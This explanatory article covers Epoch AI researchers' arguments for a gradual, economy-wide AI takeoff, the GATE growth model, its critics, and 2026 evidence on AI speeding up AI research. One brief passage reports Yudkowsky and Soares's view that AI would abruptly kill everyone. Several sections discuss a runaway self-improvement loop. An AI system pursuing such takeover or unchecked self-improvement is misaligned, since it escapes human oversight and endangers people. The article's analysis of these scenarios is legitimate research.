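# Epoch AI researchers on gradual versus abrupt AI takeoff and economic deployment

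## What these researchers mean by a gradual takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest effects on the world to transforming it. Writers on the future of AI have argued about its likely course since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it on a blog. Yudkowsky expected a single AI system to improve so quickly that nobody else could keep up, while Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people and firms built on one another's work.

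Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who worked together at the research organisation Epoch AI, hold views closer to Hanson's. They argue that AI will transform the economy through the wide use of steadily improving systems rather than a sudden leap by one project. "Gradual" refers to how this transformation happens, not to its size. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Erdil and Barnett expect AI eventually to outperform people at nearly all economically valuable work, and they think growth might then be at least ten times today's rate.

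### The people and their interests

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that collects data on AI and uses it to make forecasts. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 with volunteers who gathered figures on hundreds of machine-learning models, and it became an organisation after their 2022 paper on the computing power used to train AI. The seven founders introduced at its launch included Besiroglu, its associate director, and Anson Ho, a physics graduate who was still writing for Epoch in July 2026. Erdil and Barnett joined later. The economist Andrei Potlogea worked with the group on GATE, a 2025 model of how AI automation affects economic growth.

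Barnett first published his views on takeoff in a 2019 post, before Epoch existed. On 17 April 2025, he, Besiroglu and Erdil announced a company based on those views. *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) sets out their plan to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data that would allow AI to automate the whole economy. According to the jobs site Welcome to the Jungle, the AI attempts a task, receives a grade, and learns from it. The founders estimated that the world's workers are paid about $60 trillion a year and treated that sum as their potential market. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reported that Barnett had already left Epoch and that the other two would follow in about a month. Some critics asked whether Epoch's research had been helping AI developers all along.

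So the three have a fairly direct commercial interest in the view they defend. Erdil and Barnett advised AI companies in 2025 that automating ordinary office work would pay better than building brilliant artificial scientists, and Mechanize supplies what a company needs to follow that advice. This interest cannot explain what Barnett wrote in 2019, and people do found companies because of what they already believe. But it is a good reason to check the 2025 arguments against evidence from people without a stake.

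Much of the case appeared in Epoch AI's weekly newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whose posts express their authors' views and not necessarily Epoch's official position.

### Barnett's definition

Barnett preferred the word "continuous" to "slow" or "soft". *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) repeats his 2019 definition of a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops "roughly in line with what we would have expected by extrapolating from past progress". In such a takeoff, no single project suddenly produces a system far more competent than any before it.

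He arrived at this by reversing a definition of discontinuity from Katja Grace, who studies the history of technological progress. Grace defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its earlier trend, and she measures its size in years. If a score has been rising by 10 points a year and a new system adds 100 points at once, that is a ten-year discontinuity.

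Barnett's example of fast progress without such a jump was AI-generated portraits. In 2014, researchers were using generative adversarial networks (pairs of neural networks in which one makes images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones) to produce poor black-and-white pictures of human faces. By late 2018, the same family of methods produced faces that could almost pass for photographs. In between, researchers made minor improvements with each paper and used more computing power. Barnett expected video to progress the same way, from short, crude clips to high definition. He would have been surprised if someone had produced high-definition video in 2019 with no steps in between.

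The example shows that continuous progress can be fast. It is much weaker evidence that AI in general progresses continuously, because it is a single case that Barnett picked to illustrate his point.

He acknowledged that his definition also has a weakness, because it depends on which past trend one extrapolates. Technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before. A forecaster in 1800 who extended the previous century's trend would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution, so by that measure it was a discontinuity. A forecaster who looked at a longer history of accelerating growth might have been less surprised. Some readers also preferred "gradual" or "incremental" to "continuous", because a mathematically continuous curve can still be almost vertical.

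### Four separate questions

People who argue about takeoff often misunderstand each other because they are asking different questions. One question is how long takeoff lasts. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time between roughly human-level AI and AI vastly more capable than humanity as a whole. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one takes months or years, and a slow one takes decades or centuries.

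Whether progress jumps is a separate question from how long it takes. AI capabilities could rise smoothly to their peak in eighteen months, or take thirty years to get there with a large jump in the middle. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time. With smooth progress, useful AI systems help develop their successors along the way, whereas with one sharp jump that help arrives only near the end.

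Barnett's 2019 definition rules out a project that breaks away from the technological trend, but it still allows for large differences in power. He compared AI to rifles, which became a little more accurate each decade and, as far as he could tell, never improved suddenly. The nations that could afford to manufacture them still gained an enormous advantage over those that could not. A country or company could likewise become dominant through AI that was never more than somewhat better than its rivals' AI, if it had far more of it.

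Erdil and Barnett also expect the economy to change before the most powerful AI systems exist. In their view, takeoff will be "diffuse and salient", meaning that automation will spread across a large share of all work and most people will notice it, not least through lost jobs. They call this process broad automation, the use of AI to do ordinary work across the whole economy rather than research alone. The main rival view is a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms in a runaway loop on a fixed stock of chips, perhaps while life outside the laboratory changes little. Erdil and Barnett think that loop is unlikely.

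This is a much stronger claim than the one Barnett made in 2019. Capabilities could improve smoothly but have little effect on the economy until late if regulators delayed their use or developers kept the best systems to themselves. Erdil and Barnett therefore have to argue for wide deployment on separate, economic grounds.

The researchers disagree about when takeoff will begin, which none of the four questions covers. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work. Barnett has argued for earlier dates.

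### Christiano's output test

Predictions that use words like "gradual" are hard to check. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a more testable definition. Takeoff is slow if gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Otherwise, takeoff is fast.

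If output doubles in *n* years at a constant annual rate *g*, then (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so an economy of 100 grows to 119, 141, 168 and then 200. A one-year doubling requires 100% growth. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander put the recent doubling time of the world economy at about 25 years, which implies growth of a little under 3% a year.

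| Time for world output to double | Constant annual growth |
|---|---|
| 25 years (the recent pace) | 2.8% |
| 8 years | 9.1% |
| 4 years | 18.9% |
| 2 years | 41.4% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even the "slow" case includes a period when the world economy grows more than six times as fast as it does now. The usual cutoff for explosive growth is 30% a year, which doubles the economy in about 2.6 years and so falls between the two thresholds. In 2020, Barnett used roughly the same cutoff to define another possibility, "no takeoff", in which advanced AI arrives but growth never becomes very high.

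Growth does not have to hold steady at 19% for a takeoff to count as slow. If growth is 5%, 10%, 25% and 45% in successive years and then reaches 100%, the takeoff is slow because output slightly more than doubled over the first four years. If the rates before the year of 100% are instead 3%, 3%, 10% and 30%, growth still never falls, but output has risen by only about 52% when the one-year doubling starts, so the takeoff is fast.

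The test therefore measures calendar time as well as smoothness. If AI went smoothly from modest usefulness to superhuman ability in two years, a four-year doubling might not have time to finish. Christiano's test would then class the takeoff as fast, while Barnett's definition would class it as continuous. The two agree less when the whole period is expected to be shorter.

AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) searched estimates of world output for doublings that came without an earlier doubling in at most four times as many years. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution was not such a case. A fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would thus be very unusual but not unprecedented, though estimates of output in 4000 BC are rough. According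 to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI smarter than people. In Yudkowsky and Christiano's exchange (2021), he predicted growth of around 5% a year until AI abruptly kills everyone, with no four-year doubling beforehand. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from the website of his book with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, compares AI to a nuclear pile, in which a little more uranium turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude that superintelligent AI would kill everyone whether takeoff is fast or slow.

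### Effective compute and complementary tasks

Besiroglu, Erdil and Barnett reason about all this with two ideas, one from engineering and one from economics.

Effective compute is the amount of computation that AI developers use, adjusted upward for improvements in their algorithms. Computation is measured in arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and a better algorithm gets the same result from fewer of them. Doubling an algorithm's efficiency has the same effect as doubling the FLOP, just as doubling a car's fuel efficiency extends its range as much as doubling its fuel. *GATE* (2025) therefore measures computation in effective FLOP.

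Erdil and Barnett estimated in 2025 that the computing power devoted to AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software were each growing three- to fourfold a year. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 9 to 16, or about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten), every year. A single number is convenient, but it leaves out the quality of the training data and doesn't distinguish between kinds of algorithmic improvement.

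Tasks are complementary when they need one another, so the ones not yet automated hold back total output. For example, a restaurant might have cooks who can prepare 60 meals an hour and waiters who can carry 60 to the tables. If the owner installs a machine that cooks 600 an hour, the restaurant still serves 60, or perhaps 90 if customers agree to fetch their own plates. Erdil and Barnett expect the economy to be in this condition for an extended period, with AI ahead of people at some tasks and behind them at others that matter just as much.

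The same example also raises a problem for gradualists. If the owner later buys a machine that carries plates as fast as the first one cooks, output goes from 60 to 600 in a day. Complementary tasks slow output growth in the early and middle stages of automation, but they can make it faster at the end.

The length of the middle part depends on the FLOP gap, which in the GATE model is the distance, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, between AI that starts to automate further tasks and AI that can automate all of them. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, a gap of two orders of magnitude would close in two years, before output could complete a four-year doubling. A gap of eight would take eight years to close, which would leave time for a four-year doubling.

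## How the GATE model turns computing power into economic growth

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) is a computer model of a loop between AI and the economy. Investment buys effective compute, effective compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI. Epoch AI released the model in March 2025 with a website where anyone can change its assumptions and rerun it. The reasoning behind it goes back to a 2023 review by two of its authors.

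### Workers that money can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that AI could bring explosive growth because a country can accumulate AI labour, unlike human labour, by investing more of its output in machines.

For most of history, more output led to more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output further. According to Tom Davidson's earlier Coefficient Giving report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, this link broke in the late nineteenth century, when population stopped rising with output. AI that could do human work would restore it, because output could then be spent on more workers in the form of chips and electricity.

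In standard growth models, growth then keeps speeding up as long as β + λ/φ > 1. Here β is the percentage by which output rises when machines and AI workers increase by 1%, and λ/φ measures how much research still improves technology as new ideas become harder to find. One estimate for the US economy puts λ/φ at 0.32, so β has to be above 0.68. β would be 1 if doubling all the physical inputs doubled output, but inputs that are hard to increase, such as land and energy, would lower it.

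Growth could pass 30% a year even without new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the price at about $15,000 each, based on 2023 AI hardware costs and a guess that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At that price, an economy would have to save about 20% of its output to grow that fast, which is about what Western countries have saved in the past. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, which was also within their range of estimates, explosive growth looked unlikely at 2023 prices.

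One of the nine objections they considered was that some tasks might need vastly more computation than others, so automation would take decades. A 10,000-fold rise in output spread over 80 years requires only about 12% growth a year. They replied that detailed studies had suggested a gap of at most about ten orders of magnitude in computation between AI's first noticeable effect on the economy and full automation, and that the slowest plausible takeoff would last 30 to 40 years. The same 10,000-fold rise requires 36% growth a year over 30 years and 26% over 40, so their slowest cases fall on both sides of the 30% threshold. But they expected most of the growth to come near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even".

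### From investment to automated tasks

GATE turns this argument into a simulation. Each year, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption and investment in chips, chip research, software research and ordinary capital such as buildings. The planner tries to give a typical household the best possible consumption over its lifetime.

At the start, a dollar buys about 10^18 operations a year. Better chip designs improve only the chips made afterwards, whereas better software immediately improves every chip in use. Several assumptions in *GATE* slow this process. Costs rise steeply when the planner tries to expand chip production quickly, and about 30% of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Research also has diminishing returns. With the default settings, doubling spending on software research speeds up software progress by only about 10%.

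The planner divides the resulting effective compute between training AI systems and running them. Training determines which tasks AI can do. Let *C* be the effective compute of the largest training run, *T* the amount needed to automate everything, and Δ the FLOP gap. Within the gap, the share of tasks that AI can do is

*f* = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × [log₁₀ *C* − (log₁₀ *T* − Δ)] / Δ

Below the gap the share stays at its starting value, *f*₀, and above it the share is 1.

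By default, GATE sets the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 10^25.7, and full automation at 10^36.5 FLOP, which is 10.8 orders of magnitude higher. The FLOP gap is the last 55% of this distance, or about 5.9 orders, so automation starts to rise near 10^30.6 FLOP. AI can already do 10% of tasks in the model, and the formula spreads the other 90% evenly over the gap, so each tenfold increase within it automates about 15% of all tasks.

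These numbers are very rough. The 10^36.5 comes from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated the computing power needed to train transformative AI through comparisons with the human brain and evolution. Users can choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41. The 55% is based only on weak evidence, namely that training runs would grow by five orders of magnitude in a decade at recent rates, and that several studies expected substantial automation by then.

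AI can also do harder tasks if it gets more computation while it works, for example to try many answers and pick the best. GATE allows up to 100,000 times the usual amount. Every two orders of magnitude of this extra computation count as one order of magnitude of training, so the maximum is worth 2.5 orders of magnitude of training. The largest training run therefore has to reach only about 10^28.1 FLOP before automation picks up. The model starts with about 10^28 FLOP a year for the planner to allocate. Using all of it for training would nearly reach that threshold in a year without any new chips, which helps explain why the economic effects arrive so early in the default run.

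### From automated tasks to output

Once AI can do a task, the computing power not used for training supplies "digital workers" to do it. Their number is the computing power assigned to the task divided by the amount needed to match one person. That amount ranges from 10^15 FLOP a year for the easiest tasks, a figure based on software that reads printed characters, to 10^24 for the hardest. For a task 30% of the way up this scale, the 10^28 FLOP available at the start could supply about 20 billion digital workers, compared with a human labour force of 3.6 billion.

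All this work then goes into the production function:

*Y* = *A* × [∫₀^*f* (*Lᵢ* + *Nᵢ*)^ρ d*i* + ∫_*f*^1 *Lᵢ*^ρ d*i*]^((1 − α − μ)/ρ) × *K*^α × *F*^μ

*Y* is world output. The first integral adds up the tasks that AI can do, where human workers (*L*) and digital workers (*N*) are interchangeable. The second adds up the tasks that only people can do. *K* is capital, *F* is land and other inputs in fixed supply, and *A* is the general level of technology. By default α, the capital share, is 0.35, and μ is zero, so *F* has no effect unless the user changes μ.

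The parameter ρ determines how easily one task can make up for another. The further it falls below zero, the worse the bottlenecks. The default of −0.65 comes from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States, which isn't quite the same as substitution between tasks.

Suppose AI provides unlimited labour for a third of all tasks, while capital stays the same and no worker changes jobs. Output then rises to (2/3)^(0.65/−0.65), or only 1.5 times its old level, because people still have to do everything else at the old pace. It nearly doubles if the displaced workers move to tasks that still need them. The same formula gives much larger increases as AI takes over more tasks:

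| Share of tasks with unlimited AI labour | Output if workers stay put | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Half | 2 times | 3.1 times |
| Three quarters | 4 times | 9.8 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 45 times |

In the full model capital grows too, which raises output further.

### The growth and investment figures

Potlogea and Ho (2025) ran the model in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They found that with the default settings, growth can pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and becomes explosive at around 50 to 70% automation. They had expected explosive growth, but not so long before full automation.

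They then added three frictions. Developers acted as if research were only a tenth as productive as it was, since much of the benefit would go to others. Investors thought there was a 50% chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. Workers who lost their jobs to AI never moved to other tasks. With all three frictions, growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and it became explosive around full automation.

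In the default run, the world economy also grows by 23% in 2027, almost eight times its recent pace. Potlogea and Ho called the figure "extremely unlikely" to be right. Epoch AI tells users that the model's output is not Epoch's forecast and that the numbers are much less reliable than the general patterns.

The model's investment figure is even further from reality. The planner's best choice for 2025 was to put $25 trillion into AI, nearly a quarter of world output. The GATE team estimated that major AI firms had spent about $200 billion in 2024, and OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project was one of the largest commitments when Potlogea and Ho wrote. The planner spends so much because the world's workers earn around $50 trillion a year, so getting AI that could do all their work a few years sooner would be worth an enormous amount. Making research less rewarding hardly changed the figure.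 Adding investor uncertainty lowered it to about 15% of world output, still more than $16 trillion.

They wrote that it was "not entirely clear" why the difference was so large. They suggested fear of regulation and taxes, uncertainty about robots, and conformism among investors as possible reasons. They took the result as some evidence that the world was investing too little but, as they acknowledged, it could equally mean that investors know about obstacles the model leaves out.

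In *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the model, the economists Benzell and Fradkin (2025) put the chance of growth above 20% in 2027 at about one in a thousand. Seth Benzell pointed out that such growth has to come from the whole economy, including people who mine ore by hand. He thought that even if AI capable of all non-physical work arrived immediately, there wouldn't be time to build the equipment for physical work. He also tried the most pessimistic settings on the model's website and still got 10% growth in 2030. In his view, a useful model should at least allow for the possibility of no takeoff.

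Both economists also disliked the use of a single ρ for the entire economy, which assumes that all tasks substitute for one another equally well. Trimming hedges, for example, would be as good a substitute for driving a bus as for any other task. Benzell thought that a minority of tasks with no close substitutes would hold back growth the most. Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, was more positive and expected it to become a benchmark for its treatment of technological progress. But he worried that ρ would change as AI improved. An AI system that now does routine work for an experienced employee might later supervise or replace that employee. People might also find new kinds of work, a possibility the model leaves out.

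Potlogea and Ho replied that much stricter bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration, and that if they kept adding obstacles, they would be forcing the model to give a preferred answer. They also noted that some AI researchers found the model far too conservative. They concluded that people should be optimistic about growth without being very confident, and found it hard to understand economists who were sure explosive growth was impossible.

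Their tests make it harder to dismiss explosive growth by pointing to bottlenecks in general. But the three frictions don't include slow adoption or the time needed to build robots, which were Benzell and Fradkin's main reasons for doubt. Criticism from both sides also doesn't show that the errors cancel out.

### How abrupt the takeoff is

GATE assumes that AI will improve smoothly, so its results can't show whether that is true. The automation formula is a straight line between two points on a logarithmic scale. Someone who expected AI to be of little use until a sudden breakthrough could substitute a different formula without changing the rest of the model.

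Even with the straight line, the takeoff can be gradual or abrupt depending on the FLOP gap. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI labour is unlimited in every task that AI can do, workers move freely and capital stays fixed. With the default gap of 5.9 orders of magnitude, the production function gives growth of about 36%, 45%, 62% and 99% in the first four years and 230% in the fifth. By Christiano's test this is a slow takeoff, since a four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, output more than triples in the first year, so the takeoff is fast.

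Nobody knows how large the gap is. Andrey Fradkin changed the gap fraction from 55% to 40% on the website, and the large increases in output moved from 2027 to 2028. He found it suspicious that a number "no one has a clue about" could shift the results so much. *GATE* recommends staying between 40% and 80%, or about 4.3 to 8.6 orders of magnitude with the other defaults, because a smaller gap can make automation too "jumpy" for the software to handle well. The website is therefore of little use for studying the sudden takeoff that Yudkowsky expects.

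### One planner instead of competing firms

Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will spread through the economy before the most powerful systems exist. This happens in GATE, but only because the planner puts AI to work as soon as the benefits exceed the costs. In the model, firms can't keep their best systems to themselves or be forced by rivals to release them early. *GATE* acknowledges this limitation, and that the model has no wages, prices or interest rates to compare with real ones.

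A planner is a normal starting point in economics. Golub explained in his review for Epoch AI that a planner and a perfectly competitive market would make the same choices if markets were complete and developers received the full benefit of their research. It is unclear how closely the AI industry meets these conditions. Benzell expected rival laboratories to repeat one another's training runs, and wanted to divide the model's training figures by five to account for this. Fradkin thought underinvestment was probably the bigger problem, since developers can't capture most of the value they create. Golub added that developers also impose risks on everyone else without compensating them, so they might be investing too much from society's point of view.

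Benzell also objected to how the model handles saving, a complaint he had already made to Besiroglu over lunch while the model was in progress. He wanted users to be able to set the saving rate themselves, because it determines how much output is reinvested. Automation would shift income from workers, who now receive about two thirds of it, to the owners of capital, and the two groups may save very different amounts. Governments can also change national saving by running deficits.

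### What AI research does in the model

In the model, general technology, the *A* in the production function, never improves. AI can do more and more of the world's existing work, but it can't invent a better battery or find a more efficient way to run a factory. This omission makes the model's growth projections more conservative. *GATE* explains that letting AI improve general technology would often make growth accelerate without limit, which is hard to handle in the planner's calculations.

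AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised a related objection in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*. He praised how the model turns earnings from automation into new chip factories, but thought its treatment of research amounted to "ignoring superhuman performance". AI systems that think faster or better than any person might speed up research or find new ways to build chip factories, whereas in GATE, more training mainly increases the number of human tasks that AI can do. Greenblatt found even the website's 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely. He also noted that the model doesn't account separately for the computing power used in AI experiments, although he thought experiments used more computing power than either training or useful work.

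Software improves in GATE, up to a default limit of 10,000 times its starting efficiency, but the pace depends on how much the planner spends on research. Potlogea and Ho worked out that software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the economy grew at an absurd rate, for example more than 1,000% a year. GATE therefore cannot produce a software-only singularity in which the economy hardly changes.

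## Why they expect wide deployment before automated research

GATE leaves out a software-only singularity by design, so Erdil and Barnett need other reasons for thinking one unlikely. They gave these in their 2025 Epoch AI post predicting a "diffuse and salient" takeoff. They were arguing against the heads of leading AI companies, such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expect AI to do much of its good by speeding up science. Erdil and Barnett agree that AI able to do all research would be very valuable, probably adding at least a few percentage points to yearly growth. But they deny that research would be AI's most valuable use, or that AI will take over research first.

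### Money and the lone leap

Their view also depends on Barnett's older premise that valuable abilities attract money early, which leaves little room for one project to leap ahead. He defended it in 2019, when a reader of his post on continuous takeoff brought up AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go in 2016. At least one leading Go programmer had thought this was ten years away. Barnett granted that AlphaGo was probably a real jump, but guessed that DeepMind had spent far more on Go than anyone else. He expected much smaller funding gaps for economically useful systems.

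He had no data at hand, and the jump may have been smaller than it looked. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, missing by only a year. Another reader replied to Barnett that few groups were trying to build general AI in 2019 and that DeepMind had by far the most funding, so a similar gap could appear for useful systems too.

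Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, as of October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, with Google's newest model close behind. This is fairly good evidence for Barnett's premise, at least for released models.

### How much research adds to growth

Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute only about 0.4 percentage points of this to research and development, half of it paid for by private firms and half by the public. About half of the growth came from giving workers more and better equipment. Much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

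The economy spends about 20 times as much on other labour as on research labour. The Epoch AI researchers argue that automating the work employers spend the most on would create the most value. They estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises US output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of a 1% increase in research.

One objection is that research is worth much more than firms spend on it, because inventors receive only a small part of the benefits and the rest go to competitors and customers. Erdil and Barnett reply that even if research explained all the growth in productivity beyond what extra equipment provides, a 1% rise in research spending would raise output by only about 0.3%, half as much as a 1% rise in labour would.

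That shows which total is larger, but a company with limited chips needs to know where one more AI worker would be most useful. If research has a fifth of the effect of other labour and costs a twentieth as much, an extra dollar spent on research raises output about four times as much as one spent on other labour. With the 0.3% figure, it raises output ten times as much. Research also needs laboratories and equipment, which would lower both multiples.

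Their better argument is that companies will earn more by selling AI for ordinary work than by using it for research, because most of the benefits of research go to others. The argument is least convincing for an AI company's research on its own models, because the company keeps a good part of the benefit.

### What a research job requires

Erdil and Barnett also think that research is harder to automate than it looks. They took 14 tasks of medical scientists from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and marked those that require only abstract reasoning, such as writing articles and grant applications. Six qualified, including only one of the five most important. The other eight included handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They did this labelling themselves and described it as a guess. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and again found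 that much of the work required physical presence or complex use of computers. AI that could do all of this could already do most ordinary jobs, so they expect many of those jobs to be automated first.

AI researchers don't prepare tissue samples, but Erdil argues that their work is still much messier than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it shouldn't be much easier than automating remote work in general. It might be easier, though, because AI researchers are very expensive, few regulations protect their jobs, and their employers understand this work better than they understand other jobs. Failures also matter less in research. A system that produces one brilliant idea and 99 useless ones might be valuable in a laboratory, but that failure rate could be disastrous in accounting.

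In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a staff member tried AI agents on three real tasks. One agent, asked to rebuild the GATE website, produced a working page with the wrong numbers. Another, asked to copy an article into the newsletter's publishing system, made up the footnotes. The copying is part of a dull job that takes a person about two hours. The tester gave AI a 50% chance of managing the website by late 2027 and a 50% chance of managing the copying by mid-2028.

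These failures support Erdil and Barnett's claim that AI lacked broad abilities, but the forecasts fit poorly with their order of events, since the clerical task was expected to take longer than the technical one. Coding is a large part of AI research, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, judged in May that AI could already automate coding. A list of medical scientists' tasks is a poor guide to AI research. In June, Epoch AI published a list for AI research itself, which rates how far AI automates each of over sixty tasks on a scale from 0 to 5. Those ratings are also the staff's judgement.

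### Why a runaway loop might stall

A software-only singularity would upset the order that Erdil and Barnett expect. If AI improves its own algorithms, the same chips can run more automated researchers, who can find further improvements. Erdil and Barnett thought this loop was about as likely as not to keep accelerating if research effort were all that mattered. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

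The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If *K* is the computing power for experiments, *L* is the number of researchers and both have equal weight, a standard formula for research output is

*F* = [½ × *K*^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × *L*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

Erdil and Barnett knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they pointed to a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. With σ at 0.7, the exponent on *L* is negative. If *K* stays at 1 while *L* grows without limit, the second term shrinks to zero and *F* approaches 2^(0.7/0.3), so even unlimited researchers would raise research output only about fivefold.

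| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | no gain | no gain |
| 0.7 | 2.4 times the output | 3.7 times | 5 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times | no ceiling |

This example assumes equal weights. If computing power had a weight of 30%, the ceiling would be about 17-fold. Even a fivefold increase is substantial, since it could fit five years of research into one, at least until new ideas became harder to find.

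Factories may also be a bad model for AI laboratories. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ directly from how four AI developers changed their mix of staff and computing power between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which means that researchers can easily make up for a lack of computing power. In their second model, they counted how many experiments a firm could run at close to the scale of its largest models. Such experiments had become more expensive as models grew, and σ was about zero, which means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

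Both results come from the same 27 data points and depend on the assumption that every firm in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. A software-only singularity looks plausible under the first model and implausible under the second, and the data are too weak to show which model is right.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call these findings inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are co-authors. They calculate that for AI progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips, each one-point gain on Epoch's capabilities index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since the launch of coding agents is 9%. The feedback loop between AI and AI research therefore isn't self-sustaining yet, but they think it is getting stronger.

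Bottlenecks can also ease as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats research tasks as complementary, but assumes that better AI reduces the share of them that only people can do. But the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments as a bottleneck, so it doesn't address Erdil and Barnett's main objection.

They admitted that their evidence was low quality. Erdil still put the chance of something like a software-only singularity within a decade at about 10%. He meant at least a few months in which algorithms improve ten times as fast while the stock of computing power no more than doubles.

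### Erdil's twenty years

In April 2025, Erdil supported his median of about 20 years to full automation of remote work with two rough calculations. He estimated that remote work pays about $20 trillion a year worldwide. The chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its long-run rate. But he expected a slowdown like the one after the dotcom boom. Internet companies doubled their revenue every year in the 1990s, but have doubled it at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

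His other calculation compared chips with brains. He thought AI would at first need at least as much computation as the people it replaced. He assumed that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, so all of NVIDIA's data-centre chips at the end of 2024 had about as much computing power as four million brains. In 20 years, $10 trillion a year might buy ten times the computing power of all the brains in the world. He gave a 30% chance that AI would automate all remote work within ten years.

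Revenue growth did not slow in the first year after Erdil's forecast. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first months of 2026, it was growing eightfold a year. These are AI developers' sales, not NVIDIA's, and Todd wasn't sure that Anthropic, which accounted for most of the acceleration, could keep it up. A forecast with a median of 20 years could still be right after a few exceptional years, but Erdil chose 20 over eight mainly because he expected growth to slow.

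### The forecast against the record of 2026

Erdil and Barnett predicted "a series of highly disruptive waves of automation" in ordinary jobs before AI transformed science or the economy. By late 2026, AI had made more visible progress in some kinds of research than in the labour market. In December, an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, 2026). Meanwhile, only a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026).

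Mathematics is a special case because it needs no laboratory and computers can check the proofs. Erdil and Barnett expected AI to do well at abstract reasoning. AI's effect on AI research is a bigger problem for their view.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with staff. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

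The estimated doubling is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

Erdil and Barnett had written that, "at every moment in time", AI would speed up technology mainly by automating work outside research. They meant technology as a whole. If METR is right, AI's help with research has already had a large effect in the field of AI itself, without wide automation elsewhere.

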